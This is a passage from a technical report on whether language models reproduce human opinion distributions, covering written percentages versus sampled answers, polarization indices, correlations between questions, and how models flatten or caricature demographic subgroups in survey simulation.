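Repeated answers sometimes match human judgments more closely than written percentages do. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge whether texts were offensive or abusive. On a dataset of tweets about Brexit, the written percentages had a distance of 0.36 from the human labels, compared with 0.13 for ten separate answers at a temperature near 0. All the annotators had agreed on 69% of the texts in that dataset, and when annotators agree,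 giving the same answer every time tends to match their labels better than spreading percentages across the options. The advantage of written percentages on opinion surveys therefore depends partly on how divided the public is.

Whether simulated answers or written percentages come closer to human responses also depends on how much the model knows about the people it simulates. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on personality questions with a five-point scale. When Claude Opus 5 was given only people's demographic traits, its simulated answers had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.73 from the human ones, against 0.36 for its written percentages. When it could also see each person's answers to 49 other questions, the simulated answers did slightly better, at 0.34 against 0.39. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same reversal. Detailed information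 about individuals seems to restore much of the variety that demographic personas lose.

### When the top answers disagree

The distribution a model writes out can have roughly the right shape and still favor an answer that the model doesn't give. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues had three openly available models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each country. Averaged over the models, the most likely next word and the largest written percentage corresponded to different answers on 37% of the questions.

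Neither the next-word probabilities nor the written percentages were consistently better at finding the public's most common answer. The next-word probabilities came slightly closer for Llama 3.1 70B, and the written percentages came closer for the other two models. The written percentages were better at matching how widely the public's answers were spread. Normalized entropy measures this spread, and is 0 if all the answers fall on one option and 1 if they are divided evenly among the options. When the models answered without representing any country, the next-word probabilities averaged between 0.17 and 0.51, depending on the model, and the written percentages between 0.83 and 0.87. The human answers averaged 0.77, so the written percentages were somewhat too flat and the next-word probabilities much too concentrated.

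Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two:

mixture = w × next-word probabilities + (1 − w) × written percentages

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the same for every question in a dataset. It is chosen by balancing closeness to the written percentages against a penalty whenever the mixture's top answer differs from the model's own. In the example about belief in God, a weight of 0.4 gives "important" 0.4 × 97% + 0.6 × 48% = 67.6%. This makes the model's usual answer the top answer again, but raises the distance from the public from 0.07 to 0.13.

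Across six models and the three question sets from the Meister benchmark, the mixture's top answer matched the model's own 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the written percentages. The average total variation distance from the public rose from 0.288 for the written percentages to 0.338 for the mixture. A uniform answer scored 0.363 in the original benchmark, on largely the same questions. By that comparison, the mixture loses about two-thirds of the written percentages' advantage over a uniform answer, although Liu and colleagues call the increase slight.

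Researchers also calculate the mixture only after the model has answered, so it does not change what the model tells anyone. Its top answer follows the model's opinion even where the public's is different. The mixture may be useful as a summary score, and it did lower Mongolia's suspiciously high rank for one model from second to tenth. But anyone estimating public opinion has no reason to give up accuracy to agree with the model, and researchers can study the model's behavior by observing its answers directly.

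The argument for the mixture also assumes that a model always gives its most likely answer. This is true at a temperature of 0, but at higher temperatures other answers appear. For a model like Llama, whose next-word probabilities had an entropy of 0.51, these other answers could appear fairly often.

### Choosing the reading to fit the purpose

Given these results, the claim that a model matches public opinion is incomplete unless the study states which reading it scored. A model can describe a divided public accurately and still give every user the same answer. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers as *Speak vs. Know*, states that it uses written percentages because Meister and colleagues had found them the most accurate. Their accuracy is a good reason to use them when measuring how much a model can report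 about each country, but not when measuring whose opinions the model expresses.

When the purpose is to inform someone about public opinion, developers should score the percentages a model writes, because a user who asks how Americans divide on a question wants those percentages. However, an average error like GPT-4o's 0.22 means that 22% of the answers are on the wrong option, so a model that can look up a real survey should report the survey instead. Where no survey exists, nobody can check the percentages in advance.

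A model that tells every user "about 55% say it is important" gives the same response every time, so it is not distributionally pluralistic even if the percentage is accurate. Its reply is closer to Overton pluralism, with the level of support for each view added.

Simulating respondents requires a separate answer for each simulated person, which a written distribution does not provide. Meister and colleagues suggest having the model write the percentages and then using ordinary software to draw answers from them at random. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that powerful models can also produce answers with the intended distribution themselves when the prompt includes a random seed, but cannot do so reliably without one.

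Another method is to vary the prompt. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and reworded the question for each persona, the distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Shuffling can improve a score just by flattening the answers, but here the gaps between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones, which random noise would not cause. The result was still much less accurate than the written percentages.

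None of these methods shows that a simulated person answers as the corresponding real person would. *When Synthetic Users Fail* prompted four models for single answers and for distributions. Neither kind of prompt predicted individuals' answers better than a table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that table. Researchers can tolerate this if they need only the share of the population giving each answer, but not if they are studying how particular people would react.

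To judge a deployed model, a developer should collect complete replies in separate conversations, using the same instructions and temperature that users will have. Next-word probabilities are a reasonable shortcut only if users get one-letter answers. Detecting a model that always gives the same answer doesn't take many conversations. If 200 independent replies all favor the same answer, the developer can be 95% confident that the model gives other answers less than about 1.5% of the time.

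## Polarization that averages and single-question matches conceal

A distance between distributions measures how far a model's answers are from the public's, but not whether the model makes the public look more or less divided than it is. To find out, a developer has to measure polarization, the concentration of opinion in separated camps, in both sets of answers.

Polarization is easy to confuse with disagreement, extremity and variance. Disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers. If each option on a five-point scale gets 20% of the answers, two people disagree 80% of the time. If half of the public answers 1 and half answers 5, two people disagree only 50% of the time, even though this public is clearly more polarized. Extremity is how far opinions are from the middle of the scale. If everyone answers 5, opinion is as extreme as the scale allows, but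 there is only one camp. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, treats extremeness, fragmentation and polarization as separate phenomena.

On a yes/no question, variance and polarization are not distinct. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025), which models how political elites might use cheap AI persuasion, defines polarization as distance from unanimous agreement. If a share p says yes, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when opinion is evenly split, 0.09 when 90% agree and 0 when everyone does. The chance that two randomly chosen people disagree is exactly twice the variance, so the two always rise and fall together.

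With more than two options, variance measures how spread out opinion is, whether or not people form camps. On a five-point scale, if half of the public answers 2 and half answers 4, the variance is 1. If answers are spread evenly over all five options, the variance is 2, even though there are no camps.

### The Esteban-Ray index and the effort to reach consensus

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index in 1994 that gives extra weight to large groups. Let p(x) be the share of people who hold position x:

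Esteban-Ray = K × ΣΣ p(x)^(1 + α) × p(y) × |x − y|

The sum covers every ordered pair of positions, and K only sets the units. The distance |x − y| represents how alienated two groups are from each other. The exponent α, between 0 and about 1.6, represents identification, the idea that people feel more strongly about their position when many others share it. If α were 0, the index would be proportional to the average distance between two randomly chosen people. As α increases, small groups contribute less.

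With α = 1 and distances expressed as fractions of the scale, each of the two ordered pairs in the split public contributes 0.5² × 0.5 × 1 = 0.125, for a total of 0.25. Setting K to 4 makes this score 1. For the even spread, the distances between all ordered pairs add up to 10, and each distance is weighted by 0.2³ = 0.008, so the score is 4 × 0.08 = 0.32.

Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, start from a different idea, that a public is polarized if bringing everyone to one position would take a lot of effort. The effort of reaching a position y is:

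effort = Σ p(x)^α × |x − y|^β

Their measure is the minimum effort over all choices of y. An α above 1 gives large groups more than proportional weight, and a β above 1 makes one long move take more effort than several short ones covering the same total distance. If both are 1, the consensus that takes the least effort is the median, and the measure is the average distance from it. If α is 1 and β is 2, that consensus is the mean, and the measure is the variance. To meet at 3, people would have to move an average of 1.2 steps in the evenly spread public and 2 steps in the split public. The difference of 0.8 steps is the Wasserstein distance between these two publics, and Aranda and colleagues prove that this relationship always holds when α and β are 1.

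The table compares four publics that all have a mean of 3. Each measure is scaled so that the split public scores 1.

| Public | Variance | Effort (α = 1, β = 1) | Esteban-Ray (α = 1) | Effort (α = 2, β = 1.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% on each option | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Half answer 2, half answer 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Half answer 1, half answer 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

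Variance and the simplest effort measure rank the even spread as more polarized than the two moderate camps. The other two measures reverse the order because they give large groups extra weight. Esteban and Ray thought that polarization should rise when two small neighboring groups merge. Aranda and colleagues prove that their measure does this only if α is above 1.

Experts seem to share this intuition. In an earlier study, 60 polarization researchers rated 15 hypothetical distributions. Aranda and colleagues compared the researchers' ranking with each measure's ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Effort with α = 2 and β = 1.15 scored 0.89, as did the Esteban-Ray index with α = 0.8, while the simplest effort measure scored 0.77. However, effort's 0.89 is probably somewhat too high, because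 Aranda and colleagues searched for the best α and β on the same 15 distributions.

Giving large groups extra weight can also hide the emergence of small extreme ones. Suppose positions run from 0 to 1, with 40 people at 0.25 and 60 at 0.75. If one of the 60 moves to 1, the variance rises, but the effort measure with α = β = 2 falls, because the large group has shrunk and the new one is tiny. The measure rises above its original level only when more than about 17 people move. A developer worried about small extreme groups therefore has to track them separately.

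### When the middle is a compromise and when it is not

A mean is misleading when opinion is split into opposed camps, few people are near the middle, and the middle option satisfies neither camp. Suppose half of a town wants to keep its small hospital, and the other half wants to close it and spend the money on ambulances to a larger one. The midpoint is to keep half the hospital and spend the other half of the money on ambulances. But a hospital with half its staff might be unable to run an emergency department, and half the money might buy too few ambulances. Each camp could then think the midpoint is worse than the other camp's plan.

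The same split can also have a good middle. If half of the town wants to spend nothing on new parks and half wants to spend $10 million, $5 million buys about half as many parks as the full amount. Both camps may well prefer this to an even chance of losing completely. A model that recommends the mean would be proposing a real compromise, although it should not claim that most people favor it.

The difference depends on how quickly people become dissatisfied as the outcome moves away from their position. In the split public, if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, an answer of 3 gives everyone a dissatisfaction score of 4, while an answer of 1 gives half of the people 16 and the other half 0, for an average of 8. If people accept only answers within one step of their own, 3 satisfies nobody and 1 satisfies half. The response distribution is the same in both cases, so a developer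 has to ask people directly whether they would accept the middle option.

The mean can misrepresent opinion even when variance is low. If half of people answer 2 and half answer 4, the variance is only 1, but nobody gives the mean answer of 3. If 20% answer 1, 60% answer 3 and 20% answer 5, the variance is higher, at 1.6, but most people give the mean answer.

Even a workable compromise can demand more of one side than the other. Aranda and colleagues prove that when two camps differ in size, the smaller one always bears more of the total effort of reaching the consensus that minimizes that total. If 10% of people are at 0, 90% are at 1, and effort is measured as squared distance, that consensus is the mean, 0.9. The minority's total effort is then 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 and the majority's is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the minority bears nine times as much in total and 81 times as much per person.

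### Compression toward the center

When people's answers are far apart, models often answer near the middle of the scale. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026) compares three small open models with the World Values Survey on how important God is in people's lives, from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10, the most common choice. When Bielik-11B, a Polish model, answered 100 times as such a man, it gave a 5 about 90% of the time. The Wasserstein distance between its answers and the real ones was about 3.3 steps on the scale.

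A scale from 1 to 10 has no middle option, but Starnini and colleagues note that many people treat 5 as the midpoint. Bielik's answer therefore looks neutral, although few of these men were neutral on the question.

American answers overall had a large peak at 10 and a smaller one at 1, with a mean of 6.7. Google's Gemma3-12B mostly answered 7 for Americans, so comparing means would make it look excellent, but its average distance from the American groups was 2.6 steps. The paper says Gemma answered 7 for nearly every group in all three countries studied, but this is hard to reconcile with its distance of only 1.8 steps for Chinese groups. China's mean was 2.8, and a model that always answers 7 must be at least 4.2 steps from a public with that mean.

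Compression also appears in a much larger set of models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models profiles of real Lithuanian employees, with 11 fields including age, role and sector, and had them complete a 68-item questionnaire about work. Although the prompt told the models to use the full scale, they chose its ends 22 percentage points less often than the 263 employees in the survey and its midpoint 17 percentage points more often. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers across the questionnaire was 0.79 scale points for the models and 1.19 for the employees.

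For polarization, the spread between people on the same item matters more. The median model's standard deviation was 0.55 times the human one on items about job performance and 0.47 times on items about work engagement, so its variance was 30% and 22% of the human variance. These questions are not political, and the employees may not have been polarized about them, but a model that removes most of the variance would have trouble representing two opposing groups on any question.

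Averaging models' answers removes differences between people as well as errors. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged all the models' answers for each simulated employee, the result resembled the human data less than any single model's answers did.

### Exaggerated gaps between parties

Models given people's political party can exaggerate how polarized the public is. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three US surveys on issues such as climate policy, taxes, crime and abortion. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, while the standard deviation within each party was 0.41 to 0.91 times the real one. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model in the study, was the furthest from the human data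 on both measures, although Bang and colleagues tested it on only one survey.

These errors can cancel in the total variance. Suppose a country has two equal parties whose means on a seven-point scale are 3.25 and 4.75, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each. The variance between the parties is 0.75² = 0.5625 and the variance within them is 1.5² = 2.25, for a total of 2.81. If a model doubles the gap between the party means and halves the spread within each party, these two variances swap. The model still matches the country's overall mean and variance, but party accounts for 80% of the variance instead of 20%.

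A demographic profile contains little information about how religious someone is or how much they enjoy their job, so the model often gives a moderate answer. A party label suggests a definite answer, which the model then gives too consistently. In both cases, the model's answers vary too little among people with the same description, which helps to reconcile the findings.

Training can also produce too much variety. Williams and colleagues tested OpinionGPT, a set of models that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by particular groups, such as Germans or older people. Within many groups, its answers to the World Values Survey varied more than real members' answers, so it overstated their disagreement. Prompting an otherwise similar model to answer as a member of each group had the opposite effect.

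### Identical shares on two questions

Polarization across several questions means that the same people are on opposite sides of issue after issue. Response distributions for each question separately contain no information about this. In both publics below, 50% of people say yes to question A and 50% say yes to question B.

| Answers | Unrelated questions | Aligned questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 25% | 50% |
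| Yes to A only | 25% | 0% |
| Yes to B only | 25% | 0% |
| No to both | 25% | 50% |

The correlation between the two questions is 0 in the first public and 1 in the second. With ten such questions, two random people disagree on five on average in either public. But the chance that they agree on all ten is about one in a thousand if the questions are unrelated, and one in two if the questions are perfectly correlated. In the perfectly correlated case, two people who don't agree on all ten disagree on all ten.

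An uneven split on a question only slightly limits how many people could hold each combination of views. If 60% of the public supports one policy and 50% supports another, anywhere from 10% to 50% could support both.

A model that draws each answer independently gives unrelated answers to different questions, regardless of how the public's answers are related. It could match the public's distribution of answers on every question with a distance of zero and still represent two hostile camps as people with no consistent politics.

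In the US surveys, Bang and colleagues found the opposite error. Answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among simulated people as among real ones. Political scientists have long found that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideology is found mainly among people who follow politics closely. The simulated people answered as if nearly all of them followed politics closely.

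Even after Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to match the real distribution for each question, the correlations on one survey remained 1.54 and 2.43 times too strong for the two open models. Matching the distributions separately within each party corrected the gap between the parties, but the correlations still differed from the human ones more than a second human sample's would.

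### Correlations between groups and between individuals

Williams and colleagues tested whether models reproduce the pattern of correlations in the World Values Survey. For each of ten groups, they averaged the answers to every question with ordered options. They then calculated how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across the groups and compared these correlations with those in each model's answers. A score of 1 means the same pairs of questions are correlated in both.

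The fine-tuned OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the prompted personas scored 0.16, while two random halves of the human data scored 0.999. OpinionGPT had matched single questions better than the personas for eight of the ten groups, so the ranking reversed, but the poor performance of both methods matters more. Both used versions of the same small model, so larger models might do better.

These correlations are between group averages, which can hide what individuals think. Suppose a country has two equal parties, and 80% of one party and 20% of the other support each of two policies. If opinions on the policies are unrelated within each party, 34% of the country supports both (64% of the first party and 4% of the second). If the same people support both policies, 50% of the country does. The correlation between individuals' opinions on the two policies is 0.36 in the first case and 1 in the second,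 but the party averages are the same in both.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, prove that the score used by Williams and colleagues cannot detect this difference. Shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members doesn't change the group's averages, so it doesn't change the score. They also created artificial respondents whose answers to different questions were independent within each demographic group. These scored 0.994 on the World Values Survey, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the human data.

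### Testing whole answer profiles

Kumagae and Kaneko instead compare complete answer profiles, meaning all of one respondent's answers together. They took 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies, which asks about voting and party politics. Six models simulated 100 respondents for each of several hundred demographic groups. The models answered one question at a time and could see up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

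The distance between two profiles is the average difference between their answers. The researchers measured the distance from each real person to the closest simulated one and took the 95th percentile of these distances. They then did the same with each real person's closest human match. The respondent coverage gap is the first figure divided by the second. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample represents real people as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

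They compared the models with statistical methods that use no language model. The simplest draws each answer independently from the group's real distribution for that question. A Gaussian copula also reproduces the correlations between questions. For each artificial respondent, it draws one normally distributed random number per question, with the correlations between these numbers estimated from real answers. It then turns each number into an answer using cutoffs that give the correct share for each option. For two evenly divided yes/no questions, the cutoff is zero, and if the random numbers have a correlation of 0.5, a third of respondents answer yes to both, compared with a quarter under independent draws.

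| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Language models, each question corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

Every model did worse than drawing each answer independently. This comparison favors the statistical methods, which used the real answers of the people they were simulating. The last row gives a fairer comparison because the models' answers were adjusted to match the real distribution for each question. The corrected models beat independent answers, so they reflect some of the real pattern in which opinions go together, but the copula was clearly better. On the World Values Survey, the corrected models, the copula and the independent answers all had similar distances on single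 questions, so a question-by-question evaluation would hardly have distinguished them.

More computation helped only a little. With 10,000 simulated respondents per group instead of 100, three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on a subset of the World Values Survey groups, while independent answers scored 1.00. Showing the models all of a person's earlier answers improved every score, but none matched the copula's. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest models in the study, did slightly better than independent answers on the Election Studies but worse than the copula.

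A simulated public that is too polarized and one that is not polarized enough can both have a coverage gap, since both errors leave some real people without a close match. To distinguish them, Kumagae and Kaneko also measured how far each simulated person was from the nearest real one. On the World Values Survey, Llama 3.3 70B produced simulated people who were unusually close to real ones but left many other real people unrepresented, which suggests that it kept generating typical profiles. On the Election Studies, GPT-5.4 nano produced many combinations of answers unlike anyone's in the human sample.

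The Lithuanian study tests the copula more fairly, because one version was fitted only to employees whom the models did not simulate. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored each sample from 0 to 1 on a mixture of single-question distributions, correlations and other relationships in the data. The best model scored 0.81 and this copula 0.82, while the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89. Whether the best model or the copula ranks higher depends on how much weight each component gets. Still, 36 of the 37 models did worse than a method that does not use the meaning of the questions.

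A copula needs existing answers to the same questions, so it cannot predict opinion on a new issue. It is most useful as a baseline. If a developer has survey data and a language model does no better than the copula, the model adds little information beyond the data.

### What to match beyond each question

To preserve polarization, a developer has to match how each person's answers combine, as well as the gap between groups and the spread within them. Correlations between answers to different questions are the practical place to start, because twenty questions have only 190 pairs and 1,000 effective respondents are enough to estimate a weak correlation to within about 0.06.

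A simulated sample can match the correlations between questions and still get people's profiles, or combinations of answers, wrong. Suppose a survey asks three yes/no questions, everyone says yes to either one or all three, and the four profiles that fit this rule are equally common. Each question then divides the public evenly and no two questions are correlated, yet half of the eight possible profiles never occur. A survey can't estimate the share of every profile, since even 20 yes/no questions allow more than a million. A developer can instead check whether real people have close matches in the simulated sample, as Kumagae and Kaneko do.

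The simulated people also have to be consistent over time, because randomness in their answers can weaken an overly strong correlation until it matches the real one. An observed correlation is roughly the underlying one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two questions' reliabilities, where reliability is the correlation between people's answers to the same question on two occasions. Suppose the correlation between two issues is 0.3 among real people and 0.6 among perfectly consistent simulated ones. Adding enough randomness to reduce each reliability to 0.5 lowers the simulated correlation to 0.3, but the simulated people then give inconsistent answers when asked the same question again.

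Bang and colleagues found that common remedies, such as a higher temperature or an instruction to be diverse, can make simulated respondents less reliable. For one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, reliability fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Real respondents switched sides on 8.1% of questions when asked again ten days later, while the simulated ones switched on 15% to 18%.

Their alternative gives each simulated person lasting traits: a level of interest in politics, value priorities and specific issues on which the person departs from the party line. Those less interested in politics depart from the party line more often. At 90% of human reliability, this method had the smallest correlation error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. For Qwen on the survey with the ten-day follow-up, the error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the next-best method and 1.10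 for a second human sample. The results for GPT-6.1-Sol were mixed.

An assistant that talks to the public can preserve the combinations of opinions people hold only if it keeps one profile for a whole conversation. If it picked a real respondent's profile at random at the start of each conversation, its answers across many conversations would reproduce both the share of people giving each answer and the links between answers to different questions. Picking a new respondent for every question would preserve the shares but lose the links.

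Policy questions can also miss hostility between the camps. Kunievsky notes that affective polarization (dislike of the other side) can rise while the distribution of policy views stays the same. A developer who wants a model to reflect that hostility has to include questions about how people feel toward their opponents.

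## Subgroups that a population-level match can erase

A simulated public can give every answer in the right proportion but assign the answers to the wrong people. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size. In the first, 90% say yes to a policy, and in the second, 10% do, so 50% of the country says yes. The table shows two models that match that 50% exactly.

| Share saying yes | First group | Second group | Whole country |
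|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Model that ignores the groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model that swaps the groups | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Both models have a total variation distance of zero from the country's overall distribution. But the model that ignores the groups is 0.4 away from each group's distribution, and the model that swaps the groups is 0.8 away from each.

### How group errors cancel

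A country's response distribution is the population-weighted sum of its groups' distributions. For each answer option, let p be the share of a group that chose it, q the model's share for that group, and w the group's share of the population. The national gap on the option is then Σw(p − q), added up over the groups. Total variation uses the absolute value of this gap. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so:

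population distance ≤ Σ(w × group distance)

The two sides are equal only if, on each option, the model errs in the same direction for every group. By this inequality, a developer who matches every group closely will also match the population, but one who matches only the population may still misrepresent the groups. The same inequality holds for Wasserstein distance, which also adds up absolute gaps.

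The inequality also limits how much a small group can affect the population score. If a model gets every answer wrong for a group that makes up 5% of the population, the group's distance is 1, but this changes the population distance by at most 0.05. A developer could easily miss the failure, because sampling noise alone can produce a distance that large in a survey of 200 people.

In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated respondents came within four points of the population's percentages on common political questions, but the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight is a survey company with a stake in the result, and some of the error for the smallest groups is probably noise in the human data.

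A model that is not told which group to represent gives the same distribution for everyone. The distances from that distribution to those of two groups must add up to at least the distance between the groups. In the example, the groups are 0.8 apart, so no single distribution can be closer than 0.4 to both. A model can match both only if it changes its answers when someone names a group.

### Omission, flattening and caricature

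Omission means a group's distinctive answers disappear, often because the model gives the group the same answers as everyone else. Flattening means the model makes everyone in a group alike. Caricature means the model exaggerates the differences between groups.

Suppose two equal groups answer on a five-point scale. In group A, 25% answer 2, 50% answer 3 and 25% answer 4. Group B's answers are all one step higher. The table shows how each error changes the simulated answers.

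| Simulated public | Mean of A | Mean of B | Variance within each group | Variance explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Omission: B answers like A | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Flattening: all of A answers 3, all of B answers 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Caricature: A moves down one step | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 67% |

Both flattening and caricature raise the share of variance that group membership explains (the last column), so a researcher who reports only that share cannot tell which of the two has occurred.

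The same model can erase one group's difference from the population (omission) and exaggerate another's (caricature). Rennard and Xypolopoulos give an example of each from GPT-4o-mini. On a question about job worries, Hispanic Americans' answers differed from the population's by a total variation distance of 0.23, but the model gave them exactly the same distribution as the average American. On a question about paying bills, the answers of people earning $100,000 or more differed from the population's by 0.22, but in the model's answers the difference was 0.55.

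Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, looked for flattening in free-text answers. They collected answers from 3,200 people and had four models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable, answer as members of 16 groups. The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Raising the temperature did not fix this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

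For some groups, the models also sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. This resembles caricature because the model treated impaired vision as relevant to views on immigration, where it hardly matters.

### OpinionQA's group findings

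Many later studies take their method from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which compared nine models with 60 American groups in 2023. The table gives alignment scores, based on Wasserstein distance, for an OpenAI base model and a later OpenAI model trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
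| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was closer to poorer people than to richer ones, and the opposite was true of the later model. The later model was also closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it was further from all four groups than the base model was. All nine models poorly matched people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models look closer to groups with evenly spread opinions, which may explain part of this.

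The later model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden a 99% approval rating, although Democrats were more divided. The researchers wrote that the model came close to caricaturing liberals and moderates. In this report's terms, this is mainly flattening, because the model replaced a group's range of opinion with its most common answer.

In a test with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions, telling a model which group to represent helped only modestly. Most models moved closer to the named group, but the improvement tended to be similar for all groups, so the models still represented some groups better than others.

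### Minority opinions inside a group

Flattening removes people who disagree with most of their own group. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, measured this using two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, one on abortion and one on unauthorized immigrants. They sorted 6,475 respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, and had GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models answer as each group. They counted the groups in which one option had more than 95% of the answers.

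On abortion, 40% of the real groups were this close to unanimous, compared with 80% of GPT-4's. On immigration, the figure was 30% for the real groups and nearly 100% for GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models. The true gap is probably even larger, because the real groups averaged only 16 respondents, and small samples tend to understate disagreement.

Li and colleagues used the probabilities that models assign to their answers, which tend to be too concentrated. Rennard and Xypolopoulos instead had models divide 1,000 hypothetical group members among the options, and the resulting distributions were more spread out than the real ones. How researchers collect a model's answers therefore affects whether flattening appears.

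GPT-4's estimate of national opinion also changed with the number of traits in the prompt. When the personas had up to three traits, the model's most common answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to get one, which half of the real respondents chose. When the researchers added religion and combined the groups using survey weights, the most common answer became that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Just 23% of respondents chose that option. Real survey data cannot change like this, because smaller groups always add up to the larger ones.

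### Differences that real groups do not have

*When Synthetic Users Fail* compares four models with the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and with the World Values Survey. When the models wrote percentages for the American questions, their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the national distribution was only 0.011 to 0.023. But they greatly exaggerated how much demographics affect answers.

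The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variance in real answers but up to 67% in the models' answers. Education groups actually differed by less than 5 points on whether government should take more responsibility for providing for people, but they differed by 74 points in a model's answers.

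The models relied heavily on demographics but did not use them well. The best model scored 58.9% at predicting individual Americans' answers, the same as a simple table of each demographic group's usual answers. A logistic regression on the same traits reached 62.2%.

The paper also tests a practical use, finding the group that most strongly holds an attitude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong group in 50% of American cases and 72% of World Values Survey cases. The typical gap between its highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap in the American data and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey.

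These multiples are probably somewhat too high, because the models simulated only about 100 people per question. If 100 people are split evenly into seven categories that have no effect on their answers, the categories will still explain about 6% of the variance by chance. On an evenly divided yes/no question, the highest and lowest categories will typically differ by about 36 points. Chance cannot explain the result for confidence in banks, but it may explain part of the typical gap.

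*Answering the persona, not the person* largely avoids this problem because it simulates 14,000 real Europeans. It also lets readers distinguish caricature from flattening. The table splits the variance in answers into the part a person's profile predicts and the part it does not, with total human variance set to 1.

| Source | Predicted by profile | Not predicted by profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
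| Humans | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The models lacked disagreement within profiles and exaggerated the differences between profiles. These two errors partly cancelled in Gemini's total variance, as with the exaggerated party gaps.

### Religion in Asian public opinion

A high average score can hide poor alignment on a particular topic. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-mini's alignment score was 95.2% on questions that did not mention religion and 90.2% on those that did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar drop. However, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was nearly the same for both sets of questions, so the evidence that the models are especially weak on religion depends on the measure.

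How much the local language helped also depended on the measure. Prompting Gemma 3 in Sinhala instead of English reduced its Jensen-Shannon divergence from Sri Lankan answers from 0.47 to 0.32. But the Hellinger distance, which also ignores the order of options, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47.

For minority faiths, Shankar and colleagues used IndiBias, in which a model picks whether a favorable or unfavorable scenario about a religious group is more plausible. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. For GPT-4o-mini, unfavorable scenarios rated 29 points higher than favorable ones for Shia Muslims, 23 for Sunni Muslims and about 17 for Jains and Parsis. Favorable scenarios rated higher for Hindus, India's majority, but also for two minorities, Sikhs and Christians.

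These differences are modest, since a 29-point rating lead in chess means an expected score of about 54%. The test measures what a model associates with a group rather than how well it predicts the group's opinions. A model could predict Sunni Muslims' survey answers accurately and still find unfavorable stories about them more plausible, so a developer needs to test both.

### Who gains from calibration

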